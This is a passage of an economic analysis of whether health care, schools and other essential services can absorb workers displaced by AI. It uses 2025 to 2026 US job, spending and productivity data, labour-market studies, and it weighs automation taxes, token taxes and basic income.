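In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Nursing and teaching have the same problem, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

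Suppose a factory worker makes 10 lamps an hour, a home carer makes one visit an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. People buy 1,000 lamps and 100 visits, which takes 100 hours of each kind of work. Then productivity and pay double at the factory. A lamp still costs $2, but the care agency must also pay $40 an hour to keep its staff, so a visit costs $40. If people still buy ten lamps for every visit, the same 200 hours now produce about 1,333 lamps and 133 visits. Factory work falls to about 67 hours and care rises to about 133. People get more of both, and a third of the factory's workers have moved into care.

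This is the most hopeful reason to expect care and teaching to employ people whom AI displaces. But the example works because factory pay doubles, so workers can afford the more expensive visits. If AI does most of the factory's work, the firm has no reason to compete for staff, and the gains go to its owners. The number of care jobs then depends on how much care the owners buy or pay for through taxes.

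### Jobs in essential services

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first figures for October 2026. It leaves out some essential work, such as public transport, policing and hospitals that governments run.

| Service | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 24.0 million | 15.1% | +519,000 |
| Education, public and private | 14.9 million | 9.3% | −36,000 |
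| Food and drink shops | 3.2 million | 2.0% | −23,000 |
| Utilities | 0.6 million | 0.4% | +10,000 |
| All four | 42.7 million | 26.8% | +470,000 |
| Whole economy, except farms | 159.3 million | 100% | +885,000 |

Essential services employ more than a quarter of American workers, but nearly all their job growth comes from health care and social assistance, which includes home care for elderly and disabled people. Schools and food shops, which are just as essential, cut jobs.

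Health care mattered even more in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted* lists the monthly changes in jobs for that year, and the Bureau later revised December's figure. The next table adds up the monthly changes. Its 2026 column runs to November and accounts for the 78,000 jobs the Bureau has since removed from its September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

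| | 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | +686,000 | +429,000 |
| Everything else | −570,000 | +348,000 |
| All jobs | +116,000 | +777,000 |

Without health care and social assistance, American employment would have fallen in 2025. In 2026 the sector has supplied about 55 percent of new jobs, although it employs 15 percent of workers. *What are the recent trends in health sector employment?* (Telesford, Wager and colleagues, 2026) finds that employment outside health care has levelled off in recent years, while health care employment has grown steadily.

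Job growth may now be slowing. *Healthcare job growth slows amid sluggish economy* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that health care alone added 17,000 jobs in November, compared with almost 42,000 in October and a monthly average of about 30,000 over the past year. One month is weak evidence because these figures vary a lot.

The large health care sector added jobs throughout the 2007–09 recession, but other employers cut far more, and American unemployment still reached 10 percent.

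### A household budget after a pay cut

Suppose that a family has $4,000 a month and spends $2,800 of it on rent, food, energy and other necessities. It has $1,200 left for everything else. If its income falls by 15 percent, to $3,400, and it buys the same necessities, it has only $600 left. A 15 percent loss of income has halved its other spending:

percentage fall in other spending = percentage fall in income ÷ share of income not spent on necessities

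In this example, the cut in other spending is 15 ÷ 0.30 = 50 percent. A family with $12,000 a month that spends $4,800 on necessities would cut its other spending by 15 ÷ 0.60 = 25 percent. By Engel's law, poorer families usually have a smaller share of income left after necessities, so restaurants and shops with poorer customers lose a larger part of their sales.

Rising prices make the cut deeper. If the first family's necessities also cost 4 percent more, about the recent American inflation rate, the total comes to $2,912. That leaves $488 for everything else, 59 percent less than before. Baumol's cost disease tends to have the same effect wherever families pay for care or tuition themselves.

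Families can usually save something on necessities by buying cheaper food or heating fewer rooms. If the first family cuts its spending on necessities by 7.5 percent, half the percentage drop in its income, it spends $2,590 on them and $810 on other things, which is still almost a third less than before.

In each case the family spends $600 a month less in total, unless it borrows or uses its savings. Steady demand for essentials does not reduce that loss. It moves the loss onto a smaller group of businesses, and those businesses may employ more people for each dollar they receive. Rent goes largely to landlords and lenders, and utilities employ only about 612,000 people. Restaurants and bars employ 12.4 million, nearly four times as many as food and drink shops. A family that eats at home instead of going out still buys food, but it no longer pays for cooks and waiters. (Some groceries come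 from large general stores, and farms and food factories also gain from home cooking, so the comparison is rough.)

Recent job figures fit this pattern only loosely. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reports that hotels, restaurants and entertainment lost 31,000 jobs in November and 42,000 over three months. Over the year, however, they lost just 14,000 of their 16.9 million jobs, far from the collapse the family's budget would suggest if most households had taken such a cut.

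### Taxes and insurance

Health care can support total spending in a way that groceries cannot, because patients pay only about a tenth of American health spending directly. When a retired woman has a hip operation, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays most of the bill whether or not her son has lost his job, so her family does not have to give up restaurant meals to cover it.

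American job figures suggest that employment in essential services depends partly on who pays for them. Over the year to October, the home health industry added 80,000 jobs, while child care, which parents mostly pay for themselves, lost 12,000. Both kinds of work are difficult to automate. Lower birth rates or a staff shortage could also explain the fall in child care, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

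But insurance and public services also rely on wages. About half of Americans have health insurance through an employer, and workers who lose their jobs often lose the insurance too. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, covers some of them but generally pays hospitals and doctors less. Taxes on wages, mainly for Social Security and Medicare, provide about a third of federal revenue, and most income tax comes from pay.

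On $100 of a moderate salary, the employer and the worker each pay $7.65 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and the worker might pay $12 in income tax, so the government receives $27.30. If the firm replaces the worker and the full $107.65 it was spending becomes profit, corporate tax at 21 percent brings in $22.60, so the government loses only about $5. If the firm instead spends the money on equipment and deducts the cost at once, it may pay no tax on that money that year, and the government loses the full $27.30.

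On these figures, moving 3 percent of national income from wages to profits would cost the federal government about 0.1 to 0.8 percent of national income a year. The loss could become a gain later, when shareholders pay tax on dividends or on shares they sell. Revenue from taxes on production and imports has also grown faster than wages since 2015, according to Long's figures.

State and local governments are more exposed than the federal government, which can borrow, because most states have to balance their budgets. After the 2008 financial crisis, state and local governments cut hundreds of thousands of jobs, many of them in schools. About 73 percent of the education jobs in the first table are on state or local payrolls. Local schools have some protection because they get much of their money from property taxes, which do not fall with wages unless house prices also drop.

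Politicians can cut public jobs even when there is enough revenue to fund them. The federal government employed 71,000 fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier. The Indeed Hiring Lab attributed a sharp fall in federal employment in October 2025 to payments to staff who agreed to leave.

### Pay in care and service jobs

Displaced workers who move into essential services may lower the pay of the people already there. If a city has a fixed budget for home carers' wages and hires 10 percent more carers, it must pay each of them about 9 percent less (1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91). Employment in care rises, but carers as a group have no more money to spend than before.

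Workers who move also earn less, like the memo's product manager who ends up driving for Uber. The unemployment rate doesn't capture that loss, so a country could keep everyone in work this way and still have weak sales. If owners spent what the workers lost, sales would hold up, and the result would resemble growth without jobs, except that wages would fall instead of employment.

Licensing keeps displaced workers out of some of the better-paid jobs. A programmer cannot become a nurse without years of training, so most newcomers would compete for work that requires little training. Much of the recent job growth is in industries that employ many workers with little training. Of the 519,000 jobs that health care and social assistance added over the year, 229,000 were in home health services and in individual and family services, which include non-medical home care.

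Pay may fall less than this because minimum wages and negotiated pay scales limit how far employers can cut it. Many employers also seem to be short of applicants. The *HSEI Labor Brief July 2026* (2026) from Altarum, a research organisation that tracks the health sector, reports that 5.6 percent of all jobs in health care and social assistance were unfilled in May, which implies about 1.4 million vacancies. An employer with vacancies can hire newcomers without paying its existing staff less.

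But it is hard to tell whether displaced office workers are taking these jobs. In late 2025 the Hiring Lab noted that a few health care roles accounted for nearly all of that year's job growth, while people from other fields were struggling to find work. It said this worrying concentration was helping to push up unemployment. If so, the jobseekers did not match the vacancies.

### AI and robots in health care and schools

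Albrecht's hospital is slow to change, but slow adoption only delays automation. Much of the work around a patient is booking appointments, writing notes, coding bills and arguing with insurers, and AI can already do a lot of it. American insurers and related firms, which mostly handle documents, employed 90,000 fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 3 percent. That figure covers all kinds of insurance, not only health insurance, and AI may not be the cause.

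Cheaper care may not create enough extra demand to protect jobs. Insured patients hardly notice the price of treatment, and economists often put the price elasticity of demand for medical care at about 0.2. If AI enabled each health worker to treat 25 percent more patients and prices fell to match, the earlier formula gives

jobs = 1.25^(0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.84

The sector would then need nearly 4 million fewer workers, a drop of 16 percent. If insurers and governments paid less for the same care, they would have money for other things, but they wouldn't necessarily spend the savings on staff.

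The elasticity of 0.2 measures how patients respond to price, but it captures little about people who cannot get care at any price they can pay. The sector has 1.4 million vacancies, so output per worker could rise by about 6 percent just to cover the work of those unfilled jobs. In radiology, staffing and pay have both risen so far while AI reads scans. Physical care is even harder to automate, because a robot would have to lift, wash and dress a frail person safely in an ordinary home, and no robot that can do this is in wide use. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which a tutoring program cannot do.

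AI may change office work and hands-on care at different speeds. Office staff in hospitals and school districts face much the same risk of losing their jobs as office staff elsewhere, while the jobs of home carers and nursery workers may be safe for years.

### How many displaced workers these services could absorb

A rough estimate can start from health care and social assistance, since the other essential services in the table are together losing jobs. The sector added a net 470,500 jobs over the year to November, according to Wolf Street, and a net 686,000 in 2025. It hires about 650,000 people a month, but nearly as many leave, according to Altarum's rates, so most new staff replace someone who left.

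A low estimate is that the sector could take in about 0.5 million displaced workers over two years. This assumes that it grows at its recent pace and that half the new jobs go to displaced workers, with the rest going to graduates and others who would have taken them anyway. A high estimate is about 2.1 million, assuming that growth returns to the 2025 pace and that displaced workers fill every new job and half of today's vacancies.

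If unemployment rose from 4.0 percent to the Citrini memo's 10.2 percent, about 10.5 million more people would be out of work, in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Essential services could hire between 5 and 20 percent of those 10.5 million in two years.

Albrecht argues that stories about software companies cannot explain unemployment of 10 percent. He is right that software firms alone employ too few people. But if half of American jobs are office jobs, losing only about 13 percent of them, with no new jobs to replace them, would add 10.5 million people to the unemployed, even if employment in the other half stayed stable.

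Essential services could absorb many more displaced workers if automation were slower. If the same 10.5 million people lost their jobs over ten years instead of two, there would be places for about 2.4 million of them under the low assumptions and 7.6 million under the high ones, or about 23% to 72% of the total. Ten years would also give more of them time to train for better-paid jobs such as nursing and teaching. The high figure assumes that insurers and taxpayers pay for a decade of growth at the 2025 pace, and that none of the new jobs go to young people starting work.

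## What employment, output and spending show so far

U.S. unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so essential services have not yet had to absorb millions of laid-off office workers. But automation could weaken demand long before unemployment reached the 10 percent described in the Citrini memo. If it did, several official statistics would change together.

### Signs of a demand shortfall caused by AI

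If AI made productivity grow quickly, firms would hire fewer people for the jobs that AI can do, and households that lost wages would spend less. Shops, restaurants and other consumer businesses would then earn lower profits. Inflation should fall too, because firms with unsold goods find it hard to raise prices.

Fast productivity growth and weak hiring would accompany both a demand shortfall and growth without jobs. Even consumption could slow during growth without jobs, if owners invested the income that workers lost. Inflation is therefore the best way to tell the two apart.

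| Sign | Latest American figure | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast productivity growth | 2.4% over the year to the third quarter | Somewhat |
| Weak hiring in exposed jobs | 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023 | Yes, but AI may not be the main cause |
| Slowing consumption | No growth after inflation in October | For two months |
| Falling profits at consumer firms | Profits of all firms together rose | Not in the total |
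| Falling inflation | 3.8% over the year to October, up from 3.6% | No |

### Output and productivity

Productivity growth of 2.4 percent is well above the U.S. average of 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put that rate at 3.6 percent a month earlier, and its first estimate for the whole year was 2.1 percent.

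Productivity rose by 5.0 percent over the year at corporations outside finance but fell slightly in manufacturing. That pattern would fit AI doing more office work than factory work, but the figures don't show which firms use AI.

Output is growing fast. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of annualized third-quarter growth from 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. The sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment, a measure of underlying demand, grew at a 5.8 percent rate. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

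The 5.8 percent overstates demand for American output because it includes chips and servers that American firms buy abroad. Even so, Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes the blog Econbrowser, thought aggregate demand seemed to be keeping its momentum. He also noted that the Atlanta Fed's running forecast showed growth in both GDP and private demand slowing to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter (*Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, Chinn, 2026).

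### Consumer spending and profits

Consumer spending has already slowed. After inflation, it rose by 0.1 percent in September and fell very slightly in October, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Spending fell in October even though income after tax and inflation rose by 0.5 percent. Households saved 4.1 percent of their after-tax income that month, up from 3.6 percent in September, an increase worth about $120 billion a year.

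Part of the income was a one-time rebate on Medicare premiums, which people may not have spent yet. But Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) also lists dividends among the main sources of the increase. If wealthy shareholders saved most of their dividends, the saving rate would rise much as the argument predicts. The monthly figures don't show who saved the money. In September, real income fell as prices jumped by 0.5 percent, so the two months of weak spending had different causes and are poor evidence of a trend.

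Corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second. These totals include chipmakers and large technology companies, so they are weak evidence about consumer firms such as restaurants and shops, which could be earning less while the total rises. The totals do show that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's worst case, in which every firm ends up poorer, has not happened.

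### Jobs and the labour force

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026, but later revisions reduce the gain to about 807,000, or 0.5 percent. In November, private employers added 6,000 jobs and governments cut 12,000. Retailers, transport and warehousing firms, and above all hotels, restaurants and entertainment lost jobs, while manufacturers added 13,000 and builders 8,000. Job losses in consumer industries and gains in industries that supply data centres would fit a shift of spending from workers to firms, but Rainey reports only one month of these changes.

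Economists disagree about what the slow job growth means. Carl Weinberg, who called the November report strong, thinks employers are short of people to hire. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas describes a new normal in which more of the economy's growth comes from productivity. Heather Long, the chief economist of Navy Federal Credit Union, calls it a "low hire, low fire" economy, in which workers keep their jobs but people without one struggle to find work.

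The unemployment rate fell from about 4.5 to 4.0 percent over the year, but this does not show that more people are working, because the labour force shrank by 1 million. If all those people still wanted work and could not find it, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. In the household survey, which is used to calculate the rate, the number of unemployed people fell by roughly 0.9 million, so the number of people with work hardly changed. The survey of employers found 0.8 million more jobs over a similar period. The two surveys often disagree, partly because one counts people and the other counts jobs. Employment has probably grown slowly or not at all.

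Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year, which Heather Long says is the slowest growth in more than five years. This is evidence against Weinberg's view, because employers competing for scarce workers should be raising pay faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure, which includes benefits, rose by 4.2 percent and gives Weinberg more support.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National economic statistics cannot isolate the effects of AI, so researchers compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with occupations in which it can do little.

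The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. It uses monthly payroll records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the November 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to people of the same age in the least exposed occupations. The estimate in the first version, three months earlier, was 13 percent. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

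They compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so if high interest rates make a firm cut every department by a tenth, that cut doesn't affect the result. The fall in employment was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, with little or none where people use it to learn or to check their work. Pay changed much less than employment. The result also held when they left out technology companies and computer jobs.

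Part of the 16 percent relative decline comes from growth elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that one in six of these jobs disappeared. In the paper's first version, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025. The comparison within firms could also reflect earlier over-hiring. If companies hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped, exposed young workers would be hit hardest even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' check on technology companies answers that objection for the industry best known for over-hiring, but not for junior office staff in general.

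Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found almost the opposite pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. In highly exposed occupations, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimated the wage loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

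The two results conflict less than they seem to. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of the jobs in an exposed occupation, a 16 percent fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only 1.3 percent. Edlich and Slok, who look at whole occupations, could easily miss a decline that small.

Their wage result also has problems. The largest effect, 24.3 percent, is among service workers, and there is no significant effect among top earners, even though office professionals use AI most at work. The Claude records show which tasks people bring to the chatbot, not who brings them, so a home cook asking for recipes can make a chef's job look exposed. Low-paid workers' wages also grew unusually fast after the pandemic, then more slowly. Edlich and Slok's method removes slowdowns that affect every occupation equally, but this one mainly affected low-paid jobs.

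### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. It has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

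The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, the share was almost unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the damage among early-career workers.

The researchers warn that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends on the assumed trend. If an ageing population and lower immigration would have slowed white-collar employment growth by 0.3 percentage points a year since 2019 even without AI, the trend would now be about 700,000 jobs lower, which would remove nearly half the gap. The fall of 700,000 jobs since 2023 is a firmer figure because it doesn't depend on any trend.

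### What the null results can rule out

Several studies find that AI has had little or no effect on the labor market. Denmark provides the best evidence outside the United States, because researchers there can link surveys to official records of every worker's pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, in late 2023 and again in 2024. They compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with those who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Users saved only about 3 percent of their working time, which gave employers little scope to cut jobs.

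That is a tight limit, but it applies to 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions. Today's AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Danish result is good evidence that early chatbots did not cut employment, but weak evidence about employment in 2026.

In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab examined whether the mix of occupations in the United States was changing unusually fast. They measured the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the mix of November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it did over a similar period when the internet spread, and it had started changing quickly before ChatGPT's release.

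Their data come from the monthly household survey, which covers about 60,000 households. If it includes 900 people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, chance alone can move that count by about 60 in either direction, and the difference between two such counts by 9 percent. The survey could therefore miss a real fall of 6 percent among young workers, which ADP's millions of records can reveal, but it would show the loss of millions of office jobs.

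Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations also leaves out the demand externality. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers. AI directly replaces 50 of the exposed workers, and the drop in their spending then eliminates 30 more jobs in each group. Employment falls by 8 percent in the exposed group and 3 percent in the other, a difference of 5 percentage points. That difference includes the 50 jobs that AI replaced directly, but none of the 60 that disappeared because customers had less money.

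The null results limit how much AI could have reduced demand so far, because demand can't fall until somebody loses income. If workers exposed to AI earn a fifth of national income and AI has reduced their earnings by at most 1 percent, then at most 0.2 percent of national income has moved from workers to owners. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20, consumption would fall by at most about 0.14 percent of national income before any knock-on effects.

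### How much spending these losses could remove

The studies that do find effects imply small losses of spending. The table assumes that the decline in young workers' employment amounts to 400,000 jobs at $55,000 a year and that each missing white-collar job would have paid $90,000. It also assumes that nobody who lost or missed out on a job found other work.

| Evidence | Lost wages a year | Share of GDP | Fall in consumption, as a share of GDP |
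|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | $22 billion | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Edlich and Slok | $28 billion | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | $135 billion | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The last row is an upper bound, calculated as if AI caused every missing job. Consumer spending and private investment grew by about 1.2 percent of GDP in the third quarter alone, four times that bound. AI could therefore have reduced demand somewhat without visibly affecting the national figures, and the investment boom that accompanies AI would help to hide the reduction.

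### Other causes of weak spending and hiring

Tariffs and the energy shock that followed the war in Iran explain much of the pressure on household budgets. An hour's pay buys about 0.7 percent less than a year ago. If inflation had been at the Fed's 2 percent target, the same raises would have let it buy 1 percent more. Prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3 percent over the year to October, the most in three years, and Heather Long told Xinhua that "America's inflation problem is bigger than an energy shock". If she is right, strong demand may be causing some of the inflation.

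Lower immigration slows job growth even if demand doesn't fall, because there are fewer people to hire. Economists at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute estimated in 2025 that net migration to the United States could be close to zero or negative that year. Lower immigration could also look like AI's effect on productivity, because average output per hour rises when low-paid workers leave, even if nobody produces more. But if all of the million people who left the labour force had held jobs producing 40 percent of the average, their leaving would have raised productivity by only about 0.4 percent, a sixth of the actual gain.

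The effects of interest rates are harder to separate from those of AI. The Fed began raising rates sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that relied on low rates cut hiring soon afterwards. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest weakness to high interest rates and inflation. But the Fed cut its rate by 1.75 percentage points between September 2024 and December 2025. If high rates had been the main reason for the missing white-collar jobs, hiring should have started to recover, although rates were still higher than in the 2010s and cuts can take more than a year to work.

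The fall in AI shares came too late to explain October's weak spending. Reuters reported the worst day for technology shares in a year on 5 November. The fall may affect spending more in the coming months. If households spend 2 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, the Economic Policy Institute's figure, a $5 trillion loss in share wealth would reduce consumption by 0.3 percent of GDP. That equals the upper estimate of the consumption lost from all the missing white-collar jobs, so a drop in spending in early 2027 would not by itself be evidence that automation had reduced workers' purchasing power.

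### Which prediction fits

The figures show that the economy is not currently shrinking. They are also inconsistent with an overall shortfall in US demand, because inflation is well above target and the Fed has been raising interest rates to restrain spending.

The data so far best fit a pattern of growth without jobs, since output is growing quickly while hours are flat and wages have fallen behind prices. AI's part in this is uncertain. The best evidence that AI has contributed concerns young people entering occupations exposed to it, but this group is too small to explain slow job growth across the economy. Lower immigration and an ageing population would have slowed job growth even without AI.

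Demand could still fall short once data centre construction slows. The clearest sign would be several months of weak consumer spending while inflation and the saving rate both fell, because households would then be spending less for lack of income. In October, inflation and saving both rose.

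## Policies that restore purchasing power

A government that fears a loss of purchasing power can act before the statistics confirm one. It can make replacing workers less profitable, support the incomes of people who lose wages, or spread ownership of the capital that does their work. Members of Congress and executives of AI companies proposed policies of all these kinds in 2026, though none of the bills has become law. Consumer prices are rising by about 4 percent a year, so for now a policy that only added to total spending would mostly push prices up further. Many of the proposals would therefore raise their funding from AI companies or their owners.

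### A tax on automating tasks

In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms automate too much because each one ignores the sales that its layoffs cost its rivals. A tax equal to those sales corrects the decision. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou. Automating a task costs the sector ℓ in sales, and the firm already bears one Nth of that, so the tax covers the rest:

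tax per automated task = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

In the seven-firm example, each automated task reduces the sector's sales by $35, of which the automating firm loses $5. The tax is therefore the remaining $30, or 30 percent of the $100 wage. With the tax, automating a task saves a firm $40 instead of $70, so each firm automates 35 percent of its tasks, the joint optimum, instead of 65 percent.

Owners gain or lose depending on what the government does with the tax revenue. If it returns the money to the firms in equal amounts, each firm earns $6.10 more per task than before AI, compared with $1.60 more without the tax. If it keeps the money, each firm earns about $4.40 less than before AI.

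The government could also pay displaced workers. They would then spend more, so each layoff would do less harm to other firms and the right tax would be lower. If the tax on each task goes to the worker who used to do it, the rate settles at $21 and firms automate about 45 percent of their tasks. Workers' income is $77.70 per task, compared with $54.50 without the tax, while owners earn only about 80 cents less. Customers bear part of the cost. If people outside the sector spend $143 per task on its products, as in the earlier example, prices are about 7 percent higher than without the tax. A law requiring $21 in severance pay for each automated task would have the same effects in the model.

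The rate need not be exact. A tax of $15, half the right amount, would still recover three-quarters of the profit that the seven firms lose by automating too much. But the right amount is uncertain by far more than a factor of two:

- If workers spend 5 percent of their income in the sector instead of half, it is $3.
- If the sector is the whole economy, with very many firms and workers who spend 90 percent of their income, it is $63.
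- If AI also produces 20 percent more per task than a person, it rises from $30 to about $59, because firms then automate partly to take customers from one another. A tax that high would also cost customers some of the extra goods.
- If displaced workers find jobs that pay $120, the tax becomes a subsidy of about $8.60.

Legislators would therefore have to settle questions that economists still dispute before they could choose a rate.

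They would also have to measure automation. A company that replaces 4,000 support workers is easy to identify, but the researchers who counted the missing white-collar jobs attribute them to reduced hiring, which leaves no displaced workers to report. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can demand records that rival firms cannot see, including payrolls and AI purchases. Those records would show how much AI a firm buys more reliably than how many people it would otherwise have employed.

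A country that introduced the tax alone might also drive the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like those some governments have designed for carbon. Such a charge is harder to apply to services than to steel, because nobody can easily tell how much of a foreign consultant's report an AI wrote.

### Taxes on tokens and AI revenue

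Politicians have mostly proposed taxing AI itself, which is easier to measure than lost jobs. Many of the proposals would tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for. One argument for them is that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries, while the profit from an AI agent that does the same job is taxed much less, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026).

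In August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with two colleagues. The bill would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The rate would rise with unemployment, and the revenue would fund a new agency that creates jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care among the uses.

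Wossnig reports that Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on AI tokens, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) also describes proposals to tax the energy that data centres use.

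Levies of this size would barely slow automation. In the seven-firm example, AI costs $30 per task, so a 3 percent levy adds 90 cents if the AI company passes it on. Firms then automate 64 percent of their tasks instead of 65, and the levy raises 90 cents for each worker who has lost $70. A 10 percent surcharge brings the share down to 62 percent. The levy would have to be 100 percent to match the $30 automation tax. As AI gets cheaper, a percentage levy raises less for each displaced worker. Because the levy also covers AI that replaces nobody, it would raise more in total, but it would also discourage uses that help people do their jobs.

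A fixed charge per token also becomes a heavier tax as token prices fall. The writer Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarises, points out that these prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. A charge of $1 on a million tokens that sell for $10 is a 10 percent tax. If the price falls 200-fold, to 5 cents, the same charge is 20 times the price. AI companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce their tax by dividing it into fewer. Casar's bill avoids much of both problems by taxing value or revenue.

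Friedman adds that a tax on domestic AI companies favours foreign ones. Casar's bill partly addresses this in its rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that uses one to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, but the authorities would have to establish why it had installed the model.

In Wossnig's simulations, the best tax depends on where AI's owners live. A country such as Britain buys much of its AI from abroad, so the profits leave as licence fees. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or tokens largely miss this money, but a tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they leave, reaches it. The United States is home to many of the owners, so it can use progressive income and wealth taxes. These results come from a model in which AI's owners collect about an eighth of output, and nobody knows how large that share will be.

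### Basic income and taxes on profits

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In the sector model, it leaves automation at 65 percent. Suppose the payment raises sales by $5 per task. Each firm receives the $5 however many workers it replaces, so automating 65 percent of tasks is still the most profitable choice. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Automating 65 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent earns a firm $4.50 more per task before tax and $3.38 more after a 25 percent tax.

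Either policy can still support spending. If every worker in the example receives $10 from taxpayers outside the sector, workers' income per task rises from $54.50 to $64.50. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe basic income as a complement to their tax and limit their finding to payments that go equally to people with and without jobs. A basic-income campaigner writing in the newsletter Forward Future praises the paper's core idea but rejects its conclusion about basic income. Part of the disagreement is over the goal, since someone who wants families to have money for rent may not mind if firms automate just as much as before.

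Basic income could slightly increase automation, because higher profits attract new firms and each firm then bears less of the damage from its own layoffs. An eighth firm would raise the automated share from 65 to 65.6 percent.

Cost is a much stronger objection. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, nearly 10 percent of GDP. If owners paid for it, and recipients spent only 30 cents more of each dollar than owners do, consumption would rise by about 3 percent of GDP. That is ten times the largest estimate of the consumption lost so far to missing white-collar jobs, and it would add to inflation. A payment of $100 a month would offset that estimated loss. Supporters answer that people with good jobs would return much of a larger payment in taxes. That lowers the net cost, but most of the boost to spending would then come from the households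 that keep the money.

Taxes on profits can discourage investment, which the sector model leaves out, but the effect is much smaller if firms can deduct the cost of equipment immediately. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, would use such taxes mainly to raise money. His Make AI Work for Americans Act would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the fund would draw on the profits of technology companies.

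### Retraining, profit-sharing and shorter weeks

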